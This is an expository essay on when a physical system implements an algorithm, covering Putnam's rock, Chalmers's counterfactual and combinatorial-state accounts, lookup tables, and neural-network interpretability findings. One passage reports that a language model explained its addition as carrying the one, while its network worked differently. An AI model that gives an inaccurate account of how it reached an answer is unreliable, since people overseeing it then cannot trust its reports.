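# When a Physical System Implements an Algorithm: Mappings and the Restrictions They Need

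## Algorithms, physical systems and the mapping between them

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure with intermediate states between its input and its output. A physical system implements an algorithm when it carries out that procedure. A pocket calculator implements an algorithm for addition, and many researchers hold that brains and neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples, which adjusts many numerical connections) implement algorithms too. Algorithms are abstract and defined without reference to voltages, cells or wires, so we need a further account of how a physical system can carry one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the problem of computational implementation.

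The problem is hardest when two algorithms give the same answer on every input. People ordinarily assume that a given device runs one of them and not the other. Since the answers are identical, which one it runs must depend on what happens inside the device. The usual proposal is that the device's physical states correspond to the states of one algorithm but not to those of the other. An assignment of physical states to an algorithm's states is called a mapping. Most of the dispute is over which mappings count, because without restrictions almost any physical system can be mapped to almost any algorithm.

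### One function, many algorithms

The function that a device computes is the pairing of its inputs with its outputs, regardless of the steps in between. Sorting is a function that pairs the list 3, 1, 2 with the list 1, 2, 3. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, two algorithms for sorting. Quicksort picks one element, puts the smaller elements on one side of it and the larger ones on the other, and then does the same to each side. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list separately and then interleaves them.

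Two machines can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how they work internally. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) describes two machines that output zero on every input. The first does almost nothing else, while the second exhaustively checks whether the input is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result.

Nobody has drawn an exact line between one algorithm and the next, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that nobody can. One of their cases is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version takes a remainder at each step. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6. Another version only subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions for the same pair. The difference between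 the versions disappears on a machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, because the natural way to divide there is to subtract repeatedly. Blass and colleagues also give chains of small modifications that lead from one algorithm to a quite different one, with no obvious place where the change happens. A later paper with the same title (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a measure of distance between programs, partly because asking only whether two programs compute the same function is such a coarse test. That test counts an efficient method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network as the same algorithm as a brute-force search.

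A claim that a device implements an algorithm always assumes some level of detail. The claim still has content because, although Euclid's two versions are a borderline case, the zero machine and the prime tester are not.

In neural networks, the difference can matter in practice. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, devised six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva wrote each algorithm directly into a network and then generated 100 variants of it, which gave 600 networks, all at least 96% accurate. A user who saw only the answers would have little basis for telling the algorithms apart. The researchers knew which algorithm each network used because they had written it in, but a trained network's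 algorithm isn't known in advance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work on networks that learned addition with wrap-around, in which 9 o'clock plus five hours is 2 o'clock. Depending on the training settings, the networks learned one of two mechanisms, which researchers named Clock and Pizza, and a single network sometimes learned both.

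Asking a system which algorithm it implements does not help much either. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The model neither recalls the sum from a memorised table nor uses the longhand method taught in school. But when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as in the longhand method.

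### A circuit, a lookup table and a two-state machine

A small example lets us define the remaining terms exactly. Someone sees two pairs of objects, say two shapes and then two faces, and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. The answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a square and a diamond followed by a smile and a frown, since the objects differ within each pair. The answer is no for two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown. Psychologists have used the task since the 1980s to test abstract thought, because it requires judging a relation between relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees can do the task and that pigeons have not shown that they can. Two-year-old children succeed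 only with some explicit symbolic help.

Geiger and colleagues write the obvious procedure for this task as a circuit, M. Its inputs are four binary digits, A1 and A2 for the first pair and A3 and A4 for the second. It uses one kind of gate, XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

B1 is 1 when the first two bits match, B2 is 1 when the last two bits match, and C is the answer. On the input 1101, the first two bits match and the last two do not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. On 0110, neither pair matches, so B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1.

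A device can give all the same answers with no gates of this kind. It needs sixteen memory cells, one for each possible input, with the right answer already in each:

| Input | Output | Input | Output | Input | Output | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 0100 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 1100 | 1 |
| 0001 | 0 | 0101 | 1 | 1001 | 1 | 1101 | 0 |
| 0010 | 0 | 0110 | 1 | 1010 | 1 | 1110 | 0 |
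| 0011 | 1 | 0111 | 0 | 1011 | 0 | 1111 | 1 |

The device uses the four digits as an address and reads out the cell at that address. It has no component that does the job of B1 or B2. Lookup tables grow quickly. With sixteen inputs instead of four, a tree of XNOR gates needs fifteen gates, while the table needs 65,536 cells. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made famous a giant lookup table with an output for every possible series of inputs a person might receive, as an example of a system that produces the right behaviour through the wrong internal process.

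There is a third way to get these answers. An XNOR gate outputs 1 exactly when an even number of its inputs are 1, which in arithmetic modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0) is the rule XNOR(x, y) = 1 + x + y. Substituting the rules for B1 and B2 into the rule for C gives

C = 1 + (1 + A1 + A2) + (1 + A3 + A4) = 1 + A1 + A2 + A3 + A4 (modulo 2),

so C is 1 exactly when an even number of the four digits are 1. A machine can therefore read the digits one at a time and keep track only of whether it has met an even or an odd number of 1s. This is a finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. Here the states are Even and Odd, the machine starts in Even, a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. The same kind of task, with digits arriving in a stream, is the main case in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025),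 which describes the insides of trained recurrent networks (networks that read their input item by item) as automata.

The sequence of states that a machine passes through on one run is a trace. On the same two inputs the three devices agree in their answers and differ in their traces:

| Device | Trace on 1101 | Trace on 0110 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit M | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 | B1 = 0, B2 = 0, C = 1 |
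| Lookup table | cell 1101, output 0 | cell 0110, output 1 |
| Two-state machine | Even, Odd, Even, Even, Odd, output 0 | Even, Even, Odd, Even, Even, output 1 |

The two-state machine falls between the other two. After two digits, its state is Even exactly when those digits match, so at that point it has something like B1. It never has anything like B2, because once it has read the second pair, its state depends on all four digits.

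A trace records what happened on one run. To describe what would have happened if something had been different, Geiger and colleagues treat an algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value in terms of others. The three lines that define M, together with settings for the four inputs, are a causal model. An intervention is a change that overrides the rule for a variable, for instance by fixing its value. If the input is 1101 and someone holds B2 at 1, whatever A3 and A4 are, then C changes from 0 to 1 because B1 is still 1. A technician could do this on a chip with M's wiring by forcing a voltage onto one wire, but the lookup table has no wire for B2.

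M's level of detail leaves open how each gate works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found 56 ways to build XOR, the negation of XNOR, out of AND, OR and NOT in formulas at most three levels deep. The gates in a chip that implements M must be built in some particular way, so the chip also implements a more detailed algorithm that M summarizes.

### From physical states to formal ones

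Physical states are much more fine-grained than the states of any algorithm. The voltage on a wire can take a continuous range of values, while B1 has only two. Engineers therefore group voltages, counting any above some level as 1 and any below some lower level as 0. Each group is a state-type, a class of physical states that the mapping treats as alike.

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, says in general terms that a system implements a computation when its physical states can be grouped into types that correspond one-to-one with the computation's formal states, and whenever the computation goes from one formal state to another, the first physical type causes the second. Méloux and colleagues use a similar definition for neural networks. Their mapping takes the activations of a group of neurons (the numbers the neurons output) to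 a value of one of the algorithm's variables. They call the mapping consistent if running the network forward and then applying the mapping gives the same value as applying the mapping first and then running the algorithm.

An account that allows any grouping of physical states has to accept that the lookup table implements M after all. Let "B1 = 1" be the state-type covering every case in which the selected cell's address begins with 00 or 11, and let "B2 = 1" cover every case in which it ends with 00 or 11. Under this mapping, the device passes through the correct values of B1 and B2 on all sixteen inputs and then outputs the correct C. The natural objection is that A1 and A2 are compared only in the mapping, not in the device. Turning this objection into a rule requires a mapping restriction, which is a condition that a mapping must meet to count as showing implementation.

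### Two demands on a restriction

The choice of restriction also matters to computational theories of mind. One thesis of these theories, which Chalmers calls computational sufficiency, is that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind and, on some versions, for being conscious. If so, whether a brain, a robot or a wall has a mind depends on what it implements, and a loose account of implementation would imply that a great many things have minds. A second thesis, computational explanation, is that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition and behaviour. Cognitive scientists rely on it when they explain a child's success at the same-or-different task by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also rely on it whenever they name the algorithm behind a network's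 answers. If the child and the network also implement every rival algorithm, naming one algorithm does not explain what they do.

A restriction must therefore exclude rocks and walls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T through T+1 and T+2 to T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1, as would an automaton that alternates between two states. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that such a mapping exists for every finite automaton, and John Searle claimed that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. The fact that a computer can simulate a warming rock gives no reason to think that the rock computes anything.

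Even with this exclusion, a system can implement more than one algorithm. Chalmers points out that the computer on his desk runs a text editor and a clock program at once, along with parts of each. He doesn't consider this a problem as long as most computations are implemented by few systems.

The restriction must also admit the systems that people have good reason to describe as computing, some of which are less tidy than a chip. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, can work out which month comes six months after August. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. This algorithm is easy to understand, but the network represents each number as a set of positions on several circles in its activation space. One circle represents the remainder after division by 2, and others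 represent the remainders after division by 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers moved the activations along these circles, the month in the model's answer changed accordingly, though they had to push far beyond the values that occur naturally, and they regard their account as incomplete. Networks that learn the same-or-different task are similarly untidy, since they spread the values of B1 and B2 across many neurons, and few neuroscientists expect brains to represent values more neatly.

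These two demands conflict. A rule could require each variable of the algorithm to have its own part of the machine, with a code simple enough for an engineer to read off. That rule would exclude the rock and the lookup table, but it would also exclude these networks. If the rule allowed more complicated codes, the networks would qualify, but under some sufficiently complicated code the rock might qualify too.

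## Putnam's triviality argument and the demand for counterfactuals

The simple mapping account is the loosest rule about mappings. It accepts any mapping under which the physical transitions mirror the formal ones. For a finite-state automaton, it requires a mapping f from the system's physical states to the automaton's states. Whenever the system goes from a physical state p to a physical state q, the automaton's table must lead from f(p) to f(q). The system may also have many features that correspond to nothing in the automaton, such as temperature, so a warm chip and a cold chip can run the same program.

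The account explains why the same program can run on very different materials, since it doesn't refer to any material. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, collects examples that defenders of computational theories of mind had offered with approval. Ned Block described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a group of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer). Searle thought these examples should have worried the theories' defenders. Nobody claims that a carburettor could be made of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. But if a computer only needs states that someone can label 0 and 1, anything would seem to qualify.

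In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) presents the triviality argument with two premises. The first is that every physical object can be mapped to every automaton in the way the simple mapping account requires, and the second is that such a mapping is enough for implementation. Together they imply that every physical object implements every automaton. Most critics reject the second premise, but the first also needs a proof, which Putnam supplied.

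### A bucket, a wall and a rock

The idea is older than Putnam's proof. In the 1970s, Ian Hinckfuss suggested that a bucket of water in the sun could count as having the functional organization of a human being, if someone grouped the water's states in a suitable way. Philosophers call this example Hinckfuss's pail. Searle made his claim about the wall later, in a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in March 1990. He argued that the wall runs WordStar because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would implement any program, including any that the brain implements. He gave no proof, but in 1996 Jack Copeland proved a version of the claim for any object with enough distinguishable parts. As Shagrir notes, Copeland's construction lets the machine's registers (its storage locations) occupy different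 parts of the object at different times.

Putnam published his proof in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. The proof concerns automata without inputs or outputs, which go from one state to the next.

At each instant from 12:00 to 12:07, a rock has a total physical state, which Putnam calls a maximal state and which specifies the rock's makeup in perfect detail. Let s1 be the set of maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01, let s2 be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Putnam then chooses an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, so that seven steps give ABABABA. He combines s1, s3, s5 and s7 into one large physical state, a, and s2, s4 and s6 into another, b, then maps a to A and b to B. The rock is in a during the first minute, in b during the second, and continues to alternate each minute,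 as the automaton requires.

The same seven minutes will do for any other automaton of this kind. The last column below uses one that cycles through three states.

| Time | State of the rock | Automaton that alternates A, B | Automaton that cycles A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s1 | A | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | s2 | B | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | s3 | A | C |
| 12:03–12:04 | s4 | B | A |
| 12:04–12:05 | s5 | A | B |
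| 12:05–12:06 | s6 | B | C |
| 12:06–12:07 | s7 | A | A |

Chalmers points out that the meaning of "state a" stays the same from minute to minute, though it can seem to change. State a is a fixed collection of maximal states, and Putnam uses the clock times only to pick out which maximal states belong to it. The rock would be in a at midnight too if it were in one of those maximal states then.

If the proof shows what Putnam took it to show, it is a problem for computer science as well as for the theory of mind. Computer scientists put great effort into replacing slow algorithms with fast ones. Shagrir's example is the n-queens problem, which asks how to place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. A backtracking search takes exponential time, while other algorithms take polynomial time, which grows far more slowly with n. On Putnam's reading, a rock would implement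 both kinds at once, so there would be no point in looking for the faster one.

### Three premises

The construction works only if the rock's maximal states never repeat. If the rock had exactly the same makeup at 12:00:30 and at 12:01:30, that maximal state would belong to both s1 and s2, and the mapping would have to send it to both A and B. Putnam thinks maximal states never repeat because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks reaches every ordinary object and keeps changing its total state. Chalmers allows that signals from several sources might cancel out and leave some object in a cycle. He grants the premise anyway, because a proof that covered only objects that never repeat a state would still cover a vast number of objects. This seems right, and the exceptions matter little to the argument.

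Putnam must also be free to group the rock's states however he likes. The members of a have nothing in common except that the rock was in them during the odd-numbered minutes. Many people object that such a grouping is unnatural, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule it out. The grouping also depends on knowing the automaton's sequence in advance. Nobody could learn what an unfamiliar automaton does at step five by watching the rock, because they would have to work out step five by other means before they could write down the mapping for the fifth minute. This makes the rock useless as a computer, but it doesn't yet show that the rock fails to implement the automaton, since the simple mapping account doesn't require usefulness to an observer.

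The third premise is that one matching run is enough for the rock to implement the automaton. The proof matches what the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07 with what the automaton does in seven steps, but it does not cover what the rock would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers objects to this premise.

### What would have happened

When someone types 2 + 3 into a calculator and it shows 5, we assume it would have shown 6 for 2 + 4. A film of the calculator shows the same images, but it would have shown 5 whatever anyone typed. Chalmers argues that implementation depends on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. The "if" in the definition has to express a strong conditional: if the system were in state p, however it got there, it would go to state q. This is a much stronger claim than that q followed p every time during some period.

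Putnam's rock fails this test even for the transitions it goes through. The rock is open to its surroundings, and the proof covers only the surroundings it actually had. If somebody had kicked it at 12:03, it might have entered a maximal state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam argued that being in a does determine the transition to b, because a mathematically omniscient being who knew the rock's state and the conditions at its boundary could deduce the rock's later states. Chalmers replies that the deduction also uses the boundary conditions during the following minute. Those later conditions are not part of state a, so the deduction doesn't show that a leads reliably to b.

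The rock also fails for transitions that it never goes through. Suppose an automaton's table says that A leads to B, B leads to A, C leads to D, and D leads to A. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B and never reaches C or D. Putnam's construction assigns no physical states to C and D. We could assign some unused states of the rock to C, but we would have no reason to think the rock would go from them to a state assigned to D. The statement "whenever the rock was in C, it went to D" would be true as a report of what happened, but only because the rock was never in C. Chalmers therefore strengthens the definition to require that the mapping cover every state of the automaton and that a strong conditional hold for every transition in its table. Putnam's mapping does not meet this definition because it matches only one trace of the automaton.

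Putnam had considered a worry of this sort in the body of his book. Some philosophers analyse causation by asking whether b would still have occurred if a had not, and answer by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours. Putnam objected that similarity between worlds is even vaguer than the notion it is meant to explain. Chalmers's conditionals require the system to go to b in all, or perhaps most, situations in which it is in a, so they don't depend on similarity. Laws of nature have this kind of generality. If two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call that a law of gravity. Ron Chrisley, in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* (1994), had likewise argued that Putnam's notion of causation is too weak, and that his result doesn't follow if we require full causality together with inputs and outputs.

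Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition of computation, one that included causal relations among program states, would probably block the conclusion that everything implements everything. He considered this a side issue because he held that being a 0 or a 1 always depends on an observer who treats something as one, and is never a physical feature of it. Chalmers accepts only a weak version of this view. An observer can choose which of a system's several automata to describe, but whether the system implements a given one is an objective matter. *Computation in Context* (2024) takes a position between them, on which a system implements a model only relative to some way of regarding the system that the context makes salient. Once that is fixed, the paper argues, there is little reason to think that computation is trivial. It also judges that no reply to Putnam and Searle has clearly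 won.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) instead accepts that the rock matches only a trace, and argues that this is enough to undermine the view that feelings and visual experiences are functional states. He claims that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a given program on a given input. If an experience depends only on what happens while it lasts, then transitions that never occur shouldn't affect it, a doubt Tim Maudlin had also raised in 1989. This argument about consciousness gives no reason to drop the counterfactuals when asking which algorithm a device implements, because two algorithms can share a trace on one input and differ on another.

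### A clock and a dial

Chalmers himself showed that a small addition to Putnam's construction satisfies all the strong conditionals, so demanding them is not enough to exclude rocks.

The construction needs a clock, meaning any part of the system that reliably goes through a long sequence of different states whatever happens around it. The clock deals with the kick at 12:03. The construction also needs a dial, a part with many settings that stays in whichever one it is put. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain a dial, and gives marks on rocks as an example. He claims that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input.

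The four-state automaton above shows how this works. Each physical state is now a combination of a clock state and a dial setting. With the dial at 1, the mapping follows the automaton from A. This leaves C and D unused, so the mapping starts again from C with the dial at 2:

| Dial setting | Clock state 1 | Clock state 2 | Clock state 3 | Clock state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
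| 2 | C | D | A | B |

The physical state that corresponds to A is the group of all combinations marked A, and likewise for the other states. Suppose the dial stood at 1 during the actual run, so that C never occurred. If the system were in C, it would still go to D. The system is in C when the clock is in its first state and the dial is at 2. From there, the clock would tick on and the dial would stay at 2, putting the system in D. The same reasoning covers every entry in the automaton's table. For a larger automaton, we add dial settings until every state appears under at least one of them.

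The last clock state of the run still needs a successor. Chalmers solves this problem by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he says most continuous systems probably contain.

So the counterfactual requirement, by itself, does not stop ordinary objects from implementing every automaton of the kind that Putnam considered. Chalmers attributes this to the automata's lack of input. Without input, an automaton can only follow a single path that ends in a loop, or one of a few such paths, which may join. A clock and a dial together can match any such automaton, because the dial selects a path and the clock steps through it. A person's life also follows one sequence of states, but the person would have acted differently if the events around them had been different. A wind-up toy that happened to go through the same sequence would lack this sensitivity. To describe the sensitivity,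 we need automata with inputs, whose next state depends on both the current state and the input.

### The prime tester

To implement an automaton that takes inputs and gives outputs, an object must at least be able to receive and produce the right kinds of thing. Putnam accepted that we can't map these as freely as internal states, so he argued only that any system with the right relation between inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has that relation. A rock would no longer implement a chess program, but a device that gave the same moves as a chess program would implement every possible algorithm for choosing those moves.

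A clock and a dial are not enough to prove this. Suppose a device has the right outputs for the same-or-different task, and we try to map the states of its clock to Even and Odd, the states of the two-state machine for that task. After the first digit, the clock is in its second state whether the digit was 1 or 0, but the mapping would have to send that clock state to Odd in one case and to Even in the other. Putnam's method of grouping states after the fact worked only because each physical state had a single history, and now several histories lead to the same state.

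Chalmers solves this by adding an input memory, a part of the system that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A tape that records every digit so far would do. The mapping assigns a tape holding 1101 to Odd, because a machine that started in Even would be in Odd after those digits, and it assigns a tape holding 1100 to Even. It assigns every other possible tape in the same way, including tapes for inputs that nobody will ever enter. Whatever the next digit is, the tape goes to a state with the correct assignment, so the strong conditionals hold. The dial again covers any states that the machine can't reach from its starting state. If the device's outputs are right, and would have been right for other inputs too, it implements the automaton, even though the tape records only the digits and not their parity.

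The simple machine that always outputs zero, and the prime tester that does the same after a long check, show how strange this result is. Let the prime tester accept numbers up to some limit, so that it has finitely many states. It tries to divide the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stops if a division leaves no remainder. While it works, its later inputs are blanks, and it outputs zero at every step. Now take the simple machine, attach a tape that records the inputs, and map the tape to the prime tester's states:

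| Step | Tape after the input 9 | Assigned state | Tape after the input 5 | Assigned state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | dividing 9 by 2 | 5 | dividing 5 by 2 |
| 2 | 9, blank | dividing 9 by 3 | 5, blank | dividing 5 by 3 |
| 3 | 9, blank, blank | not prime | 5, blank, blank | dividing 5 by 4 |
| 4 | 9, blank, blank, blank | not prime | 5, blank, blank, blank | prime |

This device does no division. But if the input had been 7, the tape would have gone through the states assigned to the division of 7, so the counterfactuals about other inputs are all true. The outputs are also correct, since both machines always output zero. Under the strengthened definition, then, the device tests for primes. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive, but says that we seem to be stuck with it for automata of this kind.

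We could require internal states to be causally relevant to what the system does. This rule would exclude the tape, because the machine would go on printing zeros without it. But it would also exclude the real prime tester, because its divisions make no difference to its output either. Chalmers leaves open whether a rule about causal relevance could exclude the tape and keep the real tester. Such a rule would have to cover how the internal states depend on one another as well as how they affect the output.

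### Behaviourism and the lookup table

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning its connections to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by injury and causes distress, a wish for relief and wincing. Behaviourism leaves out the connections between mental states and treats pain as a disposition to behave in certain ways. Functionalists usually regard their view as an improvement because it allows that two creatures with the same behaviour could differ mentally.

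Putnam concluded that the improvement is an illusion. If a system with the right outputs automatically implements every automaton with those outputs, then having a certain functional organization is the same as behaving as if one had it. Functionalism, he wrote, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!" He was arguing against a position he had helped create in the 1960s, when he proposed that mental states are states of an abstract automaton. Even then, Shagrir notes, Putnam had remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description.

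Chalmers's corrections weaken the conclusion, but it survives. The system now needs an input memory and a dial as well as matching behaviour. But two people who behave alike could meet this condition by each carrying a video camera to record their inputs and a dial in a pocket, and no functionalist would want to say that this makes their minds the same.

Chalmers gives another argument that leads to behaviourism, and this one doesn't require cameras. Any finite-state automaton can be reduced to a smallest automaton with the same outputs for the same inputs by merging states whose differences don't affect present or later outputs. For example, a machine that stores every digit of a sequence to determine whether the number of 1s is even reduces to two states, Even and Odd. All the states of the prime tester merge into a single state that outputs zero. A system that implements the larger automaton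 also implements the smaller one. Suppose a mind depends only on the smallest automaton that can produce the system's behaviour. Then any two systems with the same behaviour have the same mind, because they reduce to the same smallest automaton. To avoid this result, a functionalist must either hold that the structure removed by merging is relevant to the mind or stop using finite-state automata to describe minds.

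The result is most troubling when applied to lookup tables. Block's giant table is a tree with a branch for each possible next input and an output stored at each position. The device's position depends on every input it has received so far, so the tree already contains an input memory and doesn't need a tape. If we map each position to the state that another automaton would be in after the same inputs, the table seems to implement that automaton, even if that automaton describes a human mind. The mapping from the sixteen-cell table for the same-or-different task to B1 and B2 is a small example. It was correct for all sixteen inputs, so the demand for counterfactuals about other inputs doesn't exclude it.

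One possible reply is that any tree someone could build would be finite, so its outermost points would have no next state and the strong conditionals would fail there. Chalmers doesn't put much weight on this, because a human being with a finite lifetime has the same problem. He is also troubled by the implication that even an infinite table would be as conscious as a person. The difficulty doesn't depend on whether anyone could build such a table. An account of implementation that can't distinguish a person from a list of stored answers can't distinguish an algorithm from the function it computes.

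### How much the counterfactuals exclude

These constructions have given the counterfactual requirement a reputation for failure. A later defence counts how many automata a system can still implement under the requirement, and compares this with the number it could implement if someone could freely rearrange its causal structure.

A small case shows why the proportion is so low. Take a system with ten internal states and two possible inputs, and leave its outputs aside. An automaton of the same size has a table with twenty entries, one for each pair of state and input, and each entry can name any of ten next states. This gives 10^20 different tables. If an engineer could rewire the system at will, it could implement any of them. With its actual wiring, it can implement an automaton only through some way of sorting its ten states into numbered groups. There are 102,247,563 ways to do this,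 and each yields at most one automaton, since the system's own transitions settle what the automaton's table must say. The system therefore implements at most about one in a trillion of the automata that it could have implemented with other wiring. In general, for a system with N states and k inputs, the proportion is at most

N^N / N^(kN) = 1 / N^((k − 1)N),

which shrinks very quickly as N grows, as long as there are at least two inputs.

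Under the simple mapping account there is no such limit, because a single run constrains the table so little. The count therefore gives good reason to think that the requirement rules out a great many automata, and that a claim about which automaton a system implements can be false in an enormous number of ways. But a tiny fraction of 10^20 is still a large number, so this will not satisfy someone who expects an account of implementation to leave each system with exactly one automaton, or a handful. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, makes the related argument that even theories that block the triviality result allow one system to implement several different complex automata at the same time.

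The count also doesn't solve the problem of the prime tester. A tape that can hold up to twenty binary digits has 2,097,151 possible states, counting the empty tape. It can implement only a negligible share of the automata that have two million states. But an automaton with two states, or with fifty, is so much smaller than the tape that the bound doesn't rule it out. A device with such a tape, a dial and the right outputs implements every automaton of that kind with the same outputs, at least until the tape is full. This is possible because a state of a finite-state automaton has no parts, so one part of the device can match it by itself while the rest produces the answers. Chalmers's remedy was to replace these automata with combinatorial-state automata, whose states consist of several components.

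## Chalmers's account: a mapping between separate parts

The state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of values, one for each component. Chalmers compares the components to the squares of a Turing machine's tape, each of which holds one symbol. Each component can take only finitely many values, which he calls its substates. A rule for each component determines its next value from the current list and inputs, although in most machines the rule uses only a few of these values and inputs.

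As long as the list is finite, these automata can calculate only what finite-state automata can, because we can give every possible list its own name, such as "state 57", and write a table of which named state follows which. But a physical system needs much more structure to implement the automaton with lists, because Chalmers requires a separate part of the system for each component of the list.

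### What a physical copy must contain

On Chalmers's account, a system implements a combinatorial-state automaton when it meets these conditions:

- The system's internal state divides into parts, one for each component, and each part occupies its own region of space.
- A mapping takes the physical states of each part to the substates of the matching component. Similar mappings cover the inputs and outputs.
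- Every transition in the automaton's rules holds as a strong conditional. If the parts were in states that map to a given list, and the system were receiving inputs that map to given formal inputs, this would cause the parts to enter states that map to the next list and would produce the right output.

Circuit M, the three XNOR gates for the same-or-different task, is easy to write in this form. Its input is the list [A1, A2, A3, A4], its internal state is [B1, B2] and its output is C. At each step, B1 becomes XNOR(A1, A2) and B2 becomes XNOR(A3, A4), while C is the XNOR of the values that B1 and B2 had before the step. Each answer therefore comes one step after its input:

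| Step | Input | B1, B2 before | B1, B2 after | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1101 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 (from the starting state) |
| 2 | 0110 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 (the answer for 1101) |
| 3 | 0000 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 (the answer for 0110) |

With sixteen inputs and four internal states, M has 64 transitions, and each needs a conditional. Chalmers allows a shorter list when a component depends on only a few others. B1 depends on two digits, so four conditionals cover it. B2 and C also need four each.

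A physical copy of M must therefore have four places for the input digits, a part for B1 with at least two kinds of state, another part in a different place for B2, and an output. The part for B1 has to respond to the first two digits in the same way whatever the last two are. The output has to match M's rule for all four combinations of the two internal parts' states, even if a technician has forced one of those parts into its state. The materials don't matter. Voltages would do, and so would people holding up cards if they reliably followed the rules.

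The conditions become much harder to meet as the number of components grows. Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 components that each take ten values. It has 10^1000 possible lists of values, and for each list a conditional specifies one of 10^1000 possible successors. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states satisfies every conditional at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). This figure assumes that the states are chosen without looking for a match. Someone who can search among mappings, as Putnam did, is more likely to find one, so the strength of the account depends on how much freedom it leaves in choosing the parts and grouping their states.

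### Why the parts must be independent

Suppose we drop the rule about regions and let the value of a component depend on the state of the whole system. M has four possible internal lists, [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1]. If we call them W, X, Y and Z, we can write a finite-state automaton with these four states and the same transitions as M. A device could implement this automaton with a single rotating switch that has four positions. If we say that B1 is 1 whenever the switch is at Y or Z, and that B2 is 1 whenever it is at X or Z, every transition matches M's, even though the device has one internal part and M has two.

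Chalmers shows that the same trick works for any combinatorial-state automaton. Without an independence condition, any system that implements the unstructured version also implements the structured one. A device with the right outputs, an input memory and a dial would then qualify again, so the move to combinatorial-state automata would not have helped.

Writing states as lists is a matter of notation until something physical has to correspond to the separate entries. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, illustrates this with prime numbers. We can code the list [B1, B2] as the single number 2^B1 × 3^B2, so that [0, 0] becomes 1, [1, 0] becomes 2, [0, 1] becomes 3 and [1, 1] becomes 6. Factoring the number recovers the list, and longer lists only need more primes. Sprevak considers the independence condition the most important element of Chalmers's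 account, but hard to spell out. Independence can't mean that people treat the parts as independent, because whether a system implements an algorithm would then depend on its observers.

### One region for each component

To make independence physical, Chalmers requires the differences that determine a component's value to lie within a limited region, and no two components may share a region. The rotating switch does not meet this requirement.

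Many ordinary computers do too. With virtual memory, an operating system moves a program's data around as space becomes free and uses pointers to record where each value currently is. A variable may be in one chip now and in another a second later, with a different variable in its old place, so neither has a fixed region. Sprevak adds cases in which several values occupy the same place at the same time. AM radio carries many signals through the same space on different frequencies, and a computer could use frequencies in this way to store its components. Some early computers stored data in tubes of mercury as pulses that travelled along the same path and differed only in their timing.

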